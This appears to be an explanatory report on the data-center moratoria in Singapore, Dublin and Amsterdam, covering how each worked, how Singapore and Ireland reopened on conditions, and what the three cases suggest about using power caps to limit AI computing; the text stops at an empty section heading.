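# Data-Center Moratoria in Singapore, Dublin and Amsterdam as Tests of a Power Cap

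## What is a data-center moratorium, and why treat it as an experiment in capping power?

A data center is a building full of computers that store and process data, together with the equipment that powers and cools them. Some are hyperscale sites, very large centers built for one cloud company. Others are colocation sites, whose owners rent space and power to many customers. A data-center moratorium is a temporary stop on new centers or their connections to the electricity grid. Governments usually impose one because the industry's use of power or land has outgrown what they think the place can supply.

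Singapore stopped releasing state land for data centers in 2019. Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer used planning law to halt new ones that same year. In November 2021, the energy regulator in Ireland, where the industry clusters around Dublin, set conditions for grid connections strict enough to act as a moratorium.

On 23 November 2021, that regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities (CRU), directed network companies to consider, among other things, whether an applicant's site lay in a constrained part of the system. According to an official answer in the record of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2024), the direction stemmed from advice about network constraints and security of supply from EirGrid, the company that runs the high-voltage grid. The CRU did not call its policy a moratorium, which it held would be inappropriate and contrary to government policy. According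 to *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry, the criteria nonetheless had the effect of a de facto moratorium. Projects that meet the criteria can still be accepted, so the policy's reach is harder to determine than that of a declared ban.

A power cap limits the electrical power that data centers in a place may have or use. A moratorium roughly substitutes for a cap because the government refuses new capacity but leaves existing capacity alone. How well this works depends on the gap between the power that sites have under contract and the power they draw, which can last for years.

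### From an empty site to a running load

Power is the rate at which a site draws electricity, measured in megawatts (MW). Grid operators often rate connections in megavolt-amperes (MVA), which are nearly equal to megawatts for a data center. Energy is power added up over time. A site that draws one megawatt for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 gigawatt-hours (GWh), and a thousand gigawatt-hours make a terawatt-hour (TWh).

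A developer first needs a site and the money to build on it, then planning permission, then a grid connection. EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy* (2026) sets out the current Irish procedure for connections. An applicant for 1 MVA or more must already have a valid planning application on file and must meet EirGrid's staff before applying. The applicant states how much power the site will need and how quickly demand will build up to that level. Under rules of December 2025, the applicant must also identify new dispatchable generation or storage, meaning capacity that operators can turn on when the system needs it. This must be on or near the site and large enough to cover the whole request after an allowance for downtime. EirGrid expects to take about seven and a half months to make an offer if those plants already have connection offers, and up to eighteen months if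 they have only just applied for them. The offer lapses after two months. A developer who signs it holds a grid connection agreement, a contract that lets the site draw power up to its maximum import capacity (MIC). Contracted capacity is the total of these maximums, whether or not the sites use them yet.

Construction comes next, and the grid work usually takes longer than the building. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review by power engineers at Aalborg University, gives 18 to 36 months for building a data center and 5 to 10 years for the grid work. It attributes part of the delay to equipment shortages, since average waits for power cables and large transformers roughly doubled between 2021 and 2024. From planning to connection, it lists ten years in Amsterdam and four in Singapore. It gives no figure for Dublin because of the pause there.

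A finished data center also doesn't draw its full power on the first day. Tenants of a colocation site arrive one after another, and a cloud company installs servers as its business grows. Some sites never reach the maximum in their contract. EirGrid's *All-Island Resource Adequacy Assessment 2026-2035 Inputs & Assumptions for Ireland* therefore estimates how much of its contracted capacity each site will eventually use, based on what the site uses now and what is typical of that customer or of sites that size.

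### Four numbers for one site

Suppose a developer signs an agreement for a 100 MW site. The site's contracted capacity is 100 MW from that day, even if construction hasn't started. Some years later, three of its five planned halls are standing, each with electrical and cooling equipment for 20 MW, so its built capacity is 60 MW. Servers are still being installed, and the site's metered draw rises from 40 MW at the start of the year to 50 MW at the end, averaging 45 MW if the growth is steady. Its metered consumption for the year is 45 MW × 8,760 hours, or about 394 GWh. At the full 100 MW, it would have used 876 GWh.

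Multiplying average demand by the hours in a year is reasonable here because data centers use power at a steady rate. Based on its analysis of consumption patterns, EirGrid assumes that their demand is the same at every hour of the day, on both weekdays and weekends.

Now suppose the government stops all new connections at the end of that year. The site's agreement still stands, so its owner finishes the last two halls and fills most of the space. A few years later the site draws 80 MW, or about 701 GWh a year, which is 78% more than before and allowed under the moratorium.

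Data centers in Ireland as a whole are also forecast to use more power without any new contracts. The CRU cites an EirGrid forecast that demand already under contract will raise their annual consumption from 9.4 TWh in 2025 to 14.6 TWh in 2034, or from an average of about 1,070 MW to about 1,670 MW. Sites may fill more slowly than EirGrid expects.

Anyone who writes a power cap therefore has to choose which number to limit. For the invented site, a 60 MW ceiling on built capacity would block the last two halls and let the owner fill the first three. A 45 MW ceiling on power drawn would keep the site's draw from rising, whatever the contract allows. Ireland has recently adopted a limit on power drawn for some sites, though for a different purpose. In September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Energy Update* (2026), the CRU approved a rule that large users must stay connected through brief faults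 on the grid. A data center that cannot comply may seek a temporary exemption, which sets a monthly average limit, in megawatts, on the part of its demand that does not meet the rule. Short peaks may exceed the limit by up to 10% if the monthly average stays within it, and EirGrid will check compliance against metering data.

Even a limit on the power a site draws only loosely limits its computing. Engineers measure a site's efficiency by dividing its total power by the power that reaches its computers. This ratio is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), and its ideal value is 1.0. If the invented site has a PUE of 1.25, then 36 of its 45 MW reach the computers. Better cooling that lowered the PUE to 1.125 would deliver 40 MW to them under the same limit, and more efficient chips would increase computing further.

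### Where a government can refuse

A public authority can stop a data center from being built or running by refusing it land, planning permission, a grid connection or a fuel supply.

The earliest point at which a government can block a data center is the release of land. This works well in Singapore, where the state owns most of the land and can decline to release it. In many countries, local councils grant planning permission, but only within their own boundaries, so a developer refused by one council can apply to the next. There was therefore some benefit in the neighboring municipalities of Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer acting in the same year. A refusal to connect data centers to the grid can cover a whole region or country, and the people who decide already know how much power each applicant wants.

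The grid operator cannot stop an islanded data center, which generates its own power and has no connection to the electricity grid. The Irish Times' *What the world can learn from Ireland’s battle to power data centres* describes a 110 MW off-grid power system that opened at a Dublin data center in March 2026. The remaining way to limit such a site is through its fuel, for example by refusing it a gas network connection or a permit to burn fuel delivered by truck. None of the three moratoria began with limits on fuel.

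These refusals apply only to new data centers. Restricting the power of one that is already running requires a term in its contract. The new Irish rules include such a term, which lets EirGrid reduce a data center's maximum import capacity (MIC) or disconnect it if its nominated power plant fails and the owner has no credible plan for an immediate replacement.

| Place | Dates of the stop | Authority | Point of control | Present status |
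|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 2019 to 2022 | National government | State land | Open again, with selective allocation of new capacity |
| Ireland, chiefly around Dublin | November 2021 to December 2025 | CRU, through the network companies | Grid connection | Open again on conditions; court challenge heard in November 2026 |
| Amsterdam and Haarlemmermeer | From 2019, for about a year; limits later returned | Municipal governments | Planning permission | New projects in Amsterdam paused for lack of grid capacity |

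In Ireland, EirGrid still assesses applications that arrived before 12 December 2025 under the 2021 criteria. The policy that replaced those criteria may not last. Three environmental groups are challenging it in the High Court because it allows data centers to rely on fossil fuels, according to The Irish Times' *High Court begins hearing challenge to data centre energy policy* (2026). The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre framework* (2026) reports that lawyers for the CRU replied that the regulator had breached no climate law and that its primary role is to protect the security of supply. In the Netherlands, the obstacle has partly shifted from municipal policy to grid capacity. Song and colleagues report a pause on new projects in Amsterdam because the network has no room for large new loads.

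### What three stops can tell us

These cases matter to people who want to limit artificial intelligence because the largest AI systems need a great deal of electricity in one place, and a substation is harder to hide than software. A cap on power might therefore also cap AI computing, perhaps under an agreement between countries, though no such agreement exists. The three moratoria are among the few times governments have refused land or power to data centers as a class, so they are the closest thing to a trial of such a cap.

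The moratoria are, at best, a natural experiment. In a natural experiment, an event that researchers do not control, such as a new law, changes conditions in some places and not in others, so researchers can compare the two groups almost as if they had set up a trial. The aim is to estimate the counterfactual, which here is what would have happened in Dublin, Singapore or Amsterdam without the moratorium. Nobody can observe this, but an analyst might estimate it by extending the earlier trend or by looking at a similar city that had no moratorium. In a proper trial, chance decides who gets the treatment, and with enough cases the other differences between the groups tend to even out. Here there are only three cases, and the governments chose to act, so other differences between these cities and the ones they are compared with may remain.

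Song and colleagues compiled capacity figures for eleven data-center regions. Planned capacity is 29% of operating capacity in Amsterdam, 24% in Singapore and 55% in Dublin. In the other eight regions, including Frankfurt, London, Sydney and Virginia, planned capacity exceeds operating capacity, though only barely in London. The moratoria don't account for the whole difference. The governments acted because grid capacity or land was already short, and that shortage would have held back some projects anyway. Some of the plans elsewhere are surely speculative too, since developers often request power that they may never use.

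The timing of the moratoria also makes their effects hard to isolate. Singapore's and the first Amsterdam one overlapped with the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, which moved work and shopping online and disrupted building sites. Most of the Irish one fell after 2022, when demand for AI took off. According to Song and colleagues, users sent ChatGPT 451 million messages a day in June 2024 and 2,627 million a day a year later. Growth in electricity use during those years may reflect a weak moratorium, or a surge in demand that would have been larger without one. A before-and-after comparison therefore tends to understate what a moratorium achieved, and a comparison with cities that had ample power tends to overstate it.

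Displacement, in which companies respond to a moratorium by building elsewhere, can also distort comparisons between cities. Suppose two cities would each have added 100 MW a year. The first imposes a moratorium and adds only 40 MW, and the other 60 MW goes to the second, which adds 160 MW. An analyst who uses the second city to estimate what the first would have added without a moratorium will conclude that the moratorium prevented 120 MW, when it only moved 60 MW from one city to the other and left the total unchanged.

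The three hubs are also small. By the same regional figures, they have about 3,100 MW in operation combined, compared with 11,300 MW in Virginia alone.

Still, many useful questions can be answered without a counterfactual. Electricity meters show whether consumption rose or fell after a moratorium, and contracts show how much of any rise came from commitments made before it. If companies installed their own gas engines when they were refused grid connections, those engines can be counted. The three governments also used different measures under different legal systems, so a pattern that appears in all three places is less likely to be a local accident. Estimates of how many megawatts a moratorium prevented deserve much less confidence, because they can be no more reliable than the counterfactual behind them.

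## What did Singapore stop from 2019 to 2022, and on what terms did it reopen?

In 2019 the Singapore government told data-center companies that it was pausing their industry's growth. Official accounts cite no law or published rule for the pause. According to Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore issues data centre construction moratorium*, the government first "implicitly imposed" it in private. In early 2021 a member of parliament, Louis Chua, was still asking whether any form of moratorium existed and, if so, on what terms.

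On 1 February 2021 the trade and industry minister, Chan Chun Sing, answered a parliamentary question about new data centers. His answer, published by his ministry (MTI) as *Written reply to PQ on new data centres* (2021), is the clearest official account of what stopped. The government had paused both the release of state land for data centers and the development of data centers on "existing State land", which presumably means land that companies already leased. Without the second restriction, a company with an industrial lease could have tried to put a data center on its plot.

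Chan did not mention any limit on grid connections or on the power that operating sites could draw. He did not mention private land either, but the state owns most land in Singapore, which probably left developers little room.

Chan also did not explain which projects already under way could finish. Data Centre Magazine's *Singapore invites applications for new data centres* reports only that some existing projects and expansions were completed. Many projects may have been under way. Chan said that over the five years before his answer, the government had approved 14 data centers on industrial state land, with a combined IT capacity (the power available to the computers, excluding cooling) of 768 MW. In the five years before that, it had approved 12 centers with 307 MW. The average capacity per center rose from about 26 MW to about 55 MW. Since a data center can take up to three years to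 build, some of the later approvals were probably still under construction when the pause began.

### Why the government acted

Chan attributed the pause to this jump in approvals. Later statements put more weight on the climate. IMDA's *Launch of pilot Data Centre* (2022) describes data centers as heavy users of land, water and energy, and ties the policy to Singapore's obligations under the Paris Agreement. (IMDA, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, regulates telecoms and promotes the digital economy.) Singapore's communications ministry, MCI (2024), said the government imposed the pause to study how the industry could grow sustainably.

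MCI (2021) put data centers' electricity use in Singapore at 2.75 TWh in 2019, about 5.3% of the national total, and at 3.40 TWh in 2020, about 7%. Their use therefore rose 24% during the first full year of the pause. The ministry linked the rise to the pandemic and to more activity moving online, and expected consumption to keep growing.

The existing buildings had plenty of room for that growth. The 3.40 TWh used in 2020 equals an average draw of about 390 MW. MTI's *Written reply to PQ on data centres* (2022) puts available IT capacity at about 1,000 MW in 2021, spread over more than 70 data centers. The two figures are a year apart, and only the first includes cooling, but operators could still have more than doubled their consumption without the state releasing any land.

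### Three years or four

In that second reply, dated 11 January 2022, Chan's successor Gan Kim Yong told parliament that the government had completed its review of the industry and would be "more selective" about new data centers. Data Center Dynamics' *Singapore lifts data center moratorium but sets conditions* reported on this basis that Singapore appeared to have lifted its moratorium. But companies could not apply for new capacity until 20 July 2022, when IMDA and the Economic Development Board (EDB), the agency that promotes investment, opened a pilot competition for it.

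The government counts the pause from 2019 to 2022, and MCI called it a "three-year pause". Data Center Knowledge's *Singapore Ends Data Center Pause As It Seeks Sustainable Growth* (2023) counts four years, because the agencies awarded no capacity until July 2023. The longer count is closer to what developers experienced, and construction took longer still. DayOne, formerly the international arm of the Chinese operator GDS, now holds one of the 2023 awards. It broke ground on 25 July 2025, about six years after the pause began, according to News Hub Asia's *Singapore’s DayOne breaks ground on first hyperscale data centre in Singapore* (2025).

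### The pilot competition

The agencies chose among companies' proposals in a competition they named a Call for Application. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), a law firm's briefing, describes the terms the government had floated that spring: 10 to 30 MW for each company, a ten-year lease, and a PUE of 1.3 or less. The firm cited a press report that operators doubted the new standards were feasible. IMDA's *Summary of Pilot DC-CFA Key Parameters & Criteria* (2022), published with the call in July, kept the PUE requirement but left out the capacity range and the lease term.

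The final criteria covered sustainability, Singapore's position as a connectivity hub, and the applicant's wider contribution to the economy, including its investment, spending and research. For sustainability, a site had to reach a PUE of 1.3 or better, earn the Platinum grade of the state's Green Mark certificate for data centers, and use efficient computing equipment. Applicants also had to explain how they would use renewable energy or invest in newer sources such as hydrogen, but the published criteria set no minimum share.

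The PUE requirement applied at full IT load. Cooling and power equipment usually wastes proportionally more energy when a hall is half empty, so a site can meet the design requirement and still run less efficiently during the years it takes to fill.

On 14 July 2023 the agencies provisionally awarded about 80 MW to four bidders. EDB's *Four data centre proposals selected as part of pilot Data Centre* (2023) lists them as Equinix, GDS, Microsoft, and a consortium of the data-center builder AirTrunk and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. The agencies had received more than 20 proposals, despite the doubts about feasibility. Analysts had expected at most three winners and 60 MW, according to Mingtiandi's *Singapore launches application process for 200MW of new data centres*. EDB credited the winners with plans for liquid cooling, more submarine cables, AI computing, and links to offshore data centers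 that would complement Singapore's own.

The approvals that Chan described from before the pause averaged about 154 MW a year, so even the larger award, 80 MW, equaled only about six months' worth.

### The roadmap and the second competition

When the agencies announced the pilot awards, they said they aimed to allocate more capacity within 12 to 18 months, which would have meant by January 2025. They first published a plan, the Green Data Centre Roadmap (IMDA, 2024), which promised at least 300 MW of additional capacity "in the near term" and more for operators that used green energy. EDB's *Singapore to expand data centre capacity by at least one third* puts the green portion at another 200 MW. Together, these would add about 36% to the 1,400 MW that IMDA counted in Singapore at the time.

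The roadmap also extended the pilot's efficiency standard to every data center in the country. IMDA wants them all to reach a PUE of 1.3 or better at full load within ten years. For an older site that delivers 50 MW to its computers at a PUE of 1.5, reaching 1.3 would free 10 MW. IMDA acknowledged that PUE is an incomplete measure because it does not show how much computing the equipment does per unit of power.

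The 300 MW also had to fit the country's climate targets. In January 2025 an MP asked what share of national electricity data centers would use after the expansion, and whether the growth was compatible with emissions peaking in 2028. In MTI's *Written reply to PQ on Electricity consumption when data centres' capacities rise* (2025), Gan said that the growth was in line with the projected peak, but he did not give the share.

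The second Call for Application opened on 1 December 2025, more than ten months after the agencies' original target date. Companies had only until 5 December to register their interest, according to EDB's *Launch of second Data Centre-Call for Application* (2025). The terms in EDB's *Launch of Second Data Centre* (2025) were stricter than the pilot's. The call offered at least 200 MW, lowered the maximum PUE to 1.25, and required at least half the power to come from eligible green sources. The listed sources were biomethane, low-carbon ammonia, low-carbon hydrogen, new kinds of fuel cell with carbon capture, and solar panels on the vertical surfaces of buildings.

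The green requirement is the biggest change. Lowering PUE from 1.3 to 1.25 cuts the power a site needs to deliver 50 MW to its computers from 65 MW to 62.5 MW. Running half of such a site on hydrogen or biomethane requires fuel that may not yet be available at that scale, though a bidder can promise it years before having to buy any. IMDA warned in its own roadmap that some of the solutions it proposed might be "nascent".

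On 21 August 2026 the agencies, which had again received more than 20 proposals, provisionally allocated 50 MW to each of four operators. EDB's *Four Data Centre Proposals Selected as Part of Second Data Centre* (2026) reports that all four committed to run more than half their capacity on green energy, which exceeds the minimum. They will build on Jurong Island, an industrial island where JTC, the state's industrial landlord, is developing a low-carbon data-center park. One of them, Keppel, already has 1,900 MW of power generation on the island and expects to invest more than S$1 billion in its new center, according to The Business Times' *Digital Realty, STT GDC among data centre operators awarded 50 MW*. All four already run data centers in Singapore, according to The Straits Times' *Four operators approved to expand data centres; 200MW of new capacity allocated*.

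| | Pilot call | Second call |
|---|---|---|
| Opened | 20 July 2022 | 1 December 2025 |
| Proposals due | 21 November 2022 | 31 March 2026 |
| Highest PUE allowed, at full IT load | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| Green energy | A plan, with no published minimum | At least 50% from eligible sources |
| Proposals received | More than 20 | More than 20 |
| Provisional awards | About 80 MW, July 2023 | 200 MW, August 2026 |
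| Winners | AirTrunk with ByteDance; Equinix; GDS; Microsoft | Digital Realty; Equinix; Keppel Data Centres; ST Telemedia Global Data Centres |

### How much the state released

The two competitions awarded about 280 MW. In February 2026, MDDI (2026), the ministry now responsible for data centers, put the country's total capacity at more than 1.4 GW, so the awards equal about a fifth of capacity before the second round. They average about 40 MW a year over the seven years from 2019 to 2026, about a quarter of the earlier pace of approvals.

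Both sides of this comparison are approximate. By September 2026 the official total had risen to more than 1.6 GW. Ministers described this as existing capacity, but The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that it includes the 200 MW awarded in August, which the winners have yet to build. The 1.4 GW may likewise include the pilot's 80 MW. If it does, the awards come to 21% of the earlier total instead of 20%.

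Before the second round, MTI counted about 1,000 MW of capacity in 2021 and IMDA more than 1,400 MW in 2024, although the state had awarded only 80 MW in between. Projects approved before the pause probably account for some of the difference. The rest could come from a change in definition, since the 2021 figure covers only power for computers and the 2024 figure may cover whole sites. At an average PUE of 1.4, 1,000 MW of computing would need 1,400 MW in total, so a change in definition could account for nearly all the apparent growth. The published figures aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

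The awards are ambiguous in the same way. The agencies allocated 50 MW of "DC capacity" to each winner without saying whether this meant IT capacity or the power drawn by the whole site. If they meant IT capacity, as Chan and Gan did in their replies to parliament, four sites at a PUE of 1.25 could draw up to 250 MW in total.

### A standing ration

Singapore no longer has a moratorium in the ordinary sense, but developers still cannot build a large data center whenever they have the money and a suitable design. The government decides how many megawatts to release and when, then chooses who gets them through competitions, which EDB calls the "primary mechanism" for allocating capacity. A proposal can meet every published requirement and still lose, as may have happened to many of the unsuccessful bidders. In Ireland, a developer that meets the regulator's criteria can apply for a grid connection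 without waiting for a competition to open.

The unsuccessful bidders may also have a long wait. EDB and IMDA will review the need for another competition in 18 to 24 months, between February and August 2028, and have not promised to hold one. A comparison of the two calls by lawyers on Mondaq counts the 200 MW toward the roadmap's 300 MW, which would leave 100 MW of the original promise, plus whatever the government allows for green energy.

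Companies with what EDB calls "uniquely differentiated value propositions" can also apply outside the competitions, through the Strategic Digital Infrastructure Scheme. EDB's launch document for the second call gives no capacity limit for that scheme. The government can therefore exceed the amounts it announces for the competitions if a company offers enough in return.

Singapore rations new data-center capacity. Demand far exceeds the amount on offer, and the government selects the recipients. The ration limits additions but does not cap the country's total capacity, which the government intends to increase. Senior Minister of State Tan Kiat How told parliament in October 2026 that Singapore needs more computing but has finite land, power and water and a finite carbon budget. According to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*,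 he said the aim must be "greater value from the capacity that we host".

### Enforcing the promises

A competition of this kind encourages bidders to promise a great deal, but the promises matter only if the state can hold the winners to them. Because the awards are provisional, officials presumably have some leverage before construction. Once a center is running, they need another way to enforce the promises.

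Parliament passed the Digital Infrastructure Bill on 7 October 2026. According to MDDI's *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), every operator of a data center with a critical IT load of at least 3 MW, which CNA compares to the power demand of a large suburban mall, will need a licence. Licensed centers, old and new, will have to meet PUE requirements. The government can also make the commitments a company made to win capacity, including those on green energy and investment, conditions of its licence. The Business Times' *Singapore tables Digital Infrastructure Bill following industry feedback* reports that this applies to the strategic scheme as well as the competitions.

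For most breaches, the maximum penalty is S$1 million or 10% of the operator's annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher. A S$1 million fine would be minor for a company spending S$1 billion on one site, so the turnover figure is the main deterrent for large operators. It is unknown how firmly IMDA will use these powers. Operators will have six months to apply for a licence, but the regulators have not said how long existing centers will have to reach the efficiency standard. During the debate, some MPs asked whether the rules would drive investment to neighboring countries.

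The requirements announced so far cover efficiency, security and the promises companies made to win capacity. They set no annual limit on electricity use.

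## What did Ireland stop around Dublin from 2021 to 2025?

Ireland's limits on data centers began when EirGrid, the grid operator, changed the terms it offered new customers. In 2018 it warned data-center companies that their planned demand might exceed what the network around Dublin could carry, and it followed with a connection policy for the industry in June 2019. EirGrid expected the greater Dublin region's power needs to rise by about 38% between 2017 and 2025, as much as they had grown in the fifty years from 1930 to 1980. Its *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Consultation Paper* counted more than 1,300 MVA of data-center capacity connected or under contract, and about 1,600 MVA more in applications and serious enquiries. Almost 2,300 MVA of the total was in the Dublin region.

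EirGrid classed greater Dublin as constrained, meaning that demand there might outgrow the available supply. A data center could still connect in the region on "flexible demand" terms, which required its operator to reduce the site's load when EirGrid's control center instructed it to. In a shortage, EirGrid would first call on available generators and on other customers who had agreed to cut their use. It would then reduce the flexible load of all these data centers in the area by the same percentage, and turn to emergency measures only if the shortage persisted. If three sites had 100, 60 and 40 MW of flexible load and the area was 50 MW short, each would lose a quarter of its flexible load, or 25, 15 and 10 MW respectively.

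A company could get firm capacity, meaning supply that EirGrid would not cut in this way, by building a power plant on its own site and letting EirGrid control it. The plant had to be able to run for long periods, and EirGrid gave the example of 15 hours a day for five days in a row. EirGrid recognized that some companies would find this difficult.

The policy set no limit on the total. EirGrid dealt with applications in the order they arrived, made no offer until the applicant had planning permission, and offered at most 2 MVA for every 1,000 square meters of permitted floor space. These rules discouraged speculative requests but admitted anyone with a real project. A second version in July 2020 kept the same basic approach. By mid-2021 EirGrid had agreed to connect data centers likely to need about 1,800 MW and had applications for another 2,000 MW, according to The Irish Times' *Future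 of 30 Irish data centres uncertain as regulators propose curbing development*. Flexible demand helps when power is short for a few hours, but it helps less with a lasting shortage of power plants, which EirGrid thought could begin by 2025.

### The direction of November 2021

According to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, the regulator, the CRU, consulted on three options in June 2021. It could leave EirGrid's policy as the only control, stop connecting new data centers for several years, or have the network companies give priority to applicants with better locations, their own generation and a greater ability to cut demand. The CRU expected demand to outstrip supply soon under the first option, and it rejected the second. It chose a version of the third in which the network companies would use the criteria to decide whether an application could proceed at all, instead of giving some applicants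 priority.

The CRU issued its direction, CRU/21/124, on 23 November 2021. According to Oireachtas (2022), its authority came from section 34 of the Electricity Regulation Act 1999, which allows it to give directions on access to the grid to EirGrid and to ESB Networks, which runs the lower-voltage local network. The two companies had to consider three things about each applicant:

- whether the site was in a constrained or unconstrained region
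- whether the applicant could bring on-site dispatchable generation or storage at least equal to its demand
- whether the applicant could reduce its consumption on request when the system was under strain, both with and without its own generators

The last criterion covers two abilities. An operator who switches to on-site generators takes load off the grid while the computers keep running. Without generators, the operator has to do less computing, postpone some of it, or send it to another site.

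The CRU did not rank the criteria or set a pass mark. A network company had to stop processing an application if it was not satisfied that the connection would be consistent with the needs of the system. This gave the companies wide discretion.

The direction covered the whole country and included applications already in progress, but it exempted sites that were already connected or had fully signed connection agreements. A developer who had spent years on a project without signing therefore had to meet the new criteria. Digital Infrastructure Ireland, an industry body, later complained that the direction had ended the grid connections of projects that were ready to break ground. Given the exemption, it presumably meant applications and unsigned offers. The complaint about fairness is reasonable, but exempting every project in the queue could have let in much of the 2,000 MW that worried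 the CRU.

The regulator presented the direction as a way for the industry to keep growing. In Silicon Republic's *New directions for grid operators on data centre applications*, CRU commissioner Jim Gannon called it a "responsible and balanced approach to security of supply".

### Why lawyers called it a moratorium

EirGrid first used its discretion just before Christmas 2021, when it began telling operators that it would not connect new facilities in the Dublin area until at least 2028, according to RTÉ's *Data centre operators getting to grips with EirGrid's Dublin connection moratorium*. Industry sources quoted in Business Post's *New Dublin data centres barred from connecting to national grid* called this an "effective moratorium". EirGrid then partly reversed itself, promising to assess Dublin applications case by case, but it soon seemed to have returned to a de facto moratorium, as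 Data Center Dynamics' *EirGrid says no new applications for data centers in Dublin till 2028* reports.

EirGrid was considering just under 30 data-center applications when the CRU issued the direction. Baxtel's *EirGrid halts up to 30 potential data centers* reproduces a statement in which EirGrid said it had closed most of them or was about to. EirGrid signed 16 data-center connection agreements between 2010 and 2021 but offered none in the fifteen months after the direction, according to an Oireachtas answer of February 2023. The law firm Philip Lee says there were "virtually no" new offers after November 2021.

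The CRU and the minister nevertheless had a case, because the direction contained no ban and an applicant outside Dublin with its own power plant could in principle have succeeded. Some of the closed applications may have failed because the developers had no such plant, a requirement that others could have met. But about 97% of Ireland's data centers are around Dublin, according to Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision*, a law-firm briefing, so the refusal to connect new sites there applied where almost the whole industry had chosen to build. In 2025 the CRU itself described the network companies' practice as a "broader regional approach" and told them to look at the details of each site instead.

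The lawyers' description is more useful for comparing the Irish episode with a power cap, at least for the years up to 2023. As in any moratorium of this kind, signed contracts were unaffected.

### Who had the power to refuse

The government had much more influence over planning permission than over grid connections. Developers must apply for the two separately, as an Oireachtas answer of May 2024 explains. In 2022 councillors in South Dublin voted to bar new data centers through their county's development plan, but a government minister reversed the ban. In January of that year, a minister answering a question about grid connections told parliament that he had "no function" in the matter because it was the responsibility of the regulator, the CRU, according to the Oireachtas record. The CRU's restrictions stayed in place for four years, although the government officially supported data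 centers.

Irish and EU law limited the CRU's choices, as did the government's policy against a moratorium. Arthur Cox's legal briefing *Data centres* explains that connection policy must not discriminate between customers and that the law sets out when a network company may refuse a connection. A refusal based on an engineering assessment of one site is probably easier to defend in court than a ban on an industry.

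EirGrid's evidence about Dublin's network also made the restrictions hard to challenge. In documents it sent to the government, EirGrid described west and north Dublin as "extremely constrained". Castlebaggot in west Dublin is one of only seven large substations that feed the region's local network, and data centers had "exhausted" its capacity before construction was finished, according to RTÉ. According to an official paper reported by The Irish Times (2026), the substation had no capacity left for major housing expansion or other enterprises in the area.

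### The decision of December 2025

The CRU took four years to replace the direction. It asked for evidence in 2022, reviewed the responses in 2023, consulted again in 2024 and published a proposed decision in February 2025. From 2023, according to DLA Piper (2026), the CRU also required the network companies to consider new applicants' emissions and their contribution to decarbonizing the economy.

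CRU's *New Electricity Connection Policy for Data Centres* shows that the February 2025 proposal required only annual reports on renewable energy and emissions. The final decision of 12 December 2025, CRU/2025236, required data centres to get most of their electricity from new renewable plants. Matheson, a law firm that advises buyers of renewable power, called the change "somewhat unexpected".

Despite its title, the Large Energy Users Connection Policy applies only to data centers. The requirements for developers depend on the site's maximum import capacity (MIC).

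| Maximum import capacity | Generation or storage | New Irish renewable electricity | Location check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 MVA | No requirement | No requirement | Yes |
| 1 MVA to just under 10 MVA | On site and behind the site's own meter, enough for the full MIC | At least 80% of annual use after six years | Yes |
| 10 MVA or more | On site or nearby, with its own connection and meter, enough for the full MIC | At least 80% of annual use after six years | Yes |

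The CRU measures the whole data center, so a developer cannot split a 12 MVA project into two 6 MVA applications to get the easier terms. Almost every hyperscale and colocation site in Ireland falls in the top group, according to Mondaq's *Back Online*.

**Generation.** No power plant is available all the time, so the network companies count only part of its capacity. In the CRU's example, a 30 MVA data center needs about 34.8 MW of plant because the CRU counts on roughly 86% of it. The developer may subtract a little for renewable plants. The plant must be new and sell into the wholesale electricity market, where EirGrid can call on it like any other. Several data centers may share one plant if it is large enough.

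A data center cannot start up until its power plant is ready, or raise its demand beyond what the finished plant covers. At the CRU's ratio, a developer opening a 100 MW site in five steps of 20 MW would need about 23 MW of new plant before each step. According to Philip Lee's briefing, the rules permit no phased increase, but EirGrid's *Data Centre Connection Offer Process and Policy Version 3* (2026) allows generation and demand to grow together.

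In return, compliant data centers are exempt from mandatory demand curtailment, the forced cuts that network companies can impose on large users when supply is very short. They can still be disconnected in a system emergency, according to William Fry. This is a large change from the CRU's 2019 policy, which let a developer choose between building a plant and accepting cuts. The CRU also placed more of the financial risk on the developer. Ireland pays power plants for being available when needed, and a new plant can normally get a ten-year contract for this. A plant that serves a data center can get only one-year contracts, so that the system is not committed to a plant whose data center might never be built.

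The site has six years after it first draws power to reach the 80% renewables level. Its owner can build wind or solar farms or sign contracts with companies that do, but the farms must be new, be in Ireland and receive no money from the state's support schemes.

EirGrid's *Data Centre Technical Assessment* (2026) gives the example of a data center that draws 100 MW all year. It uses 876 GWh, of which about 701 GWh (80%) must come from renewables. Supplying this would take 200 MW of wind farms that average 40% of their maximum output, or 400 MW of solar farms that average 20%. EirGrid sometimes orders renewable plants to reduce their output because supply exceeds demand, local lines are full, or it needs other plants running to keep the grid stable. If this cut solar output by 7%, the 400 MW of panels would cover only 74% of the data center's use, and the developer would need about 30 MW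 more. EirGrid calls even these figures optimistic.

EirGrid compares annual totals, so a data center could meet the requirement with solar power and still run every winter night on electricity from other sources, probably gas in many hours.

The requirement first applies in a data center's seventh year, so one that starts up in January 2030 would have to meet it in 2036. If it fails, EirGrid may end its connection agreement or lower its MIC to the level that its renewables support. Suppose the 100 MW site had renewables for only 60% of its use, or about 526 GWh. That would be 80% of the use of a 75 MW site, so EirGrid could presumably reduce the limit to 75 MW. This is closer to a power cap than anything in the 2021 direction, because it can lower the limit of a data center that is already running. Nobody will know until the 2030s how firmly EirGrid would enforce it against a site with thousands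 of customers.

Under the 2021 direction, a constrained location counted against an applicant, but now it disqualifies the application. The CRU also required the network companies to regularly publish where the grid has capacity, so that developers can check before they buy land.

### EirGrid's process of 2026

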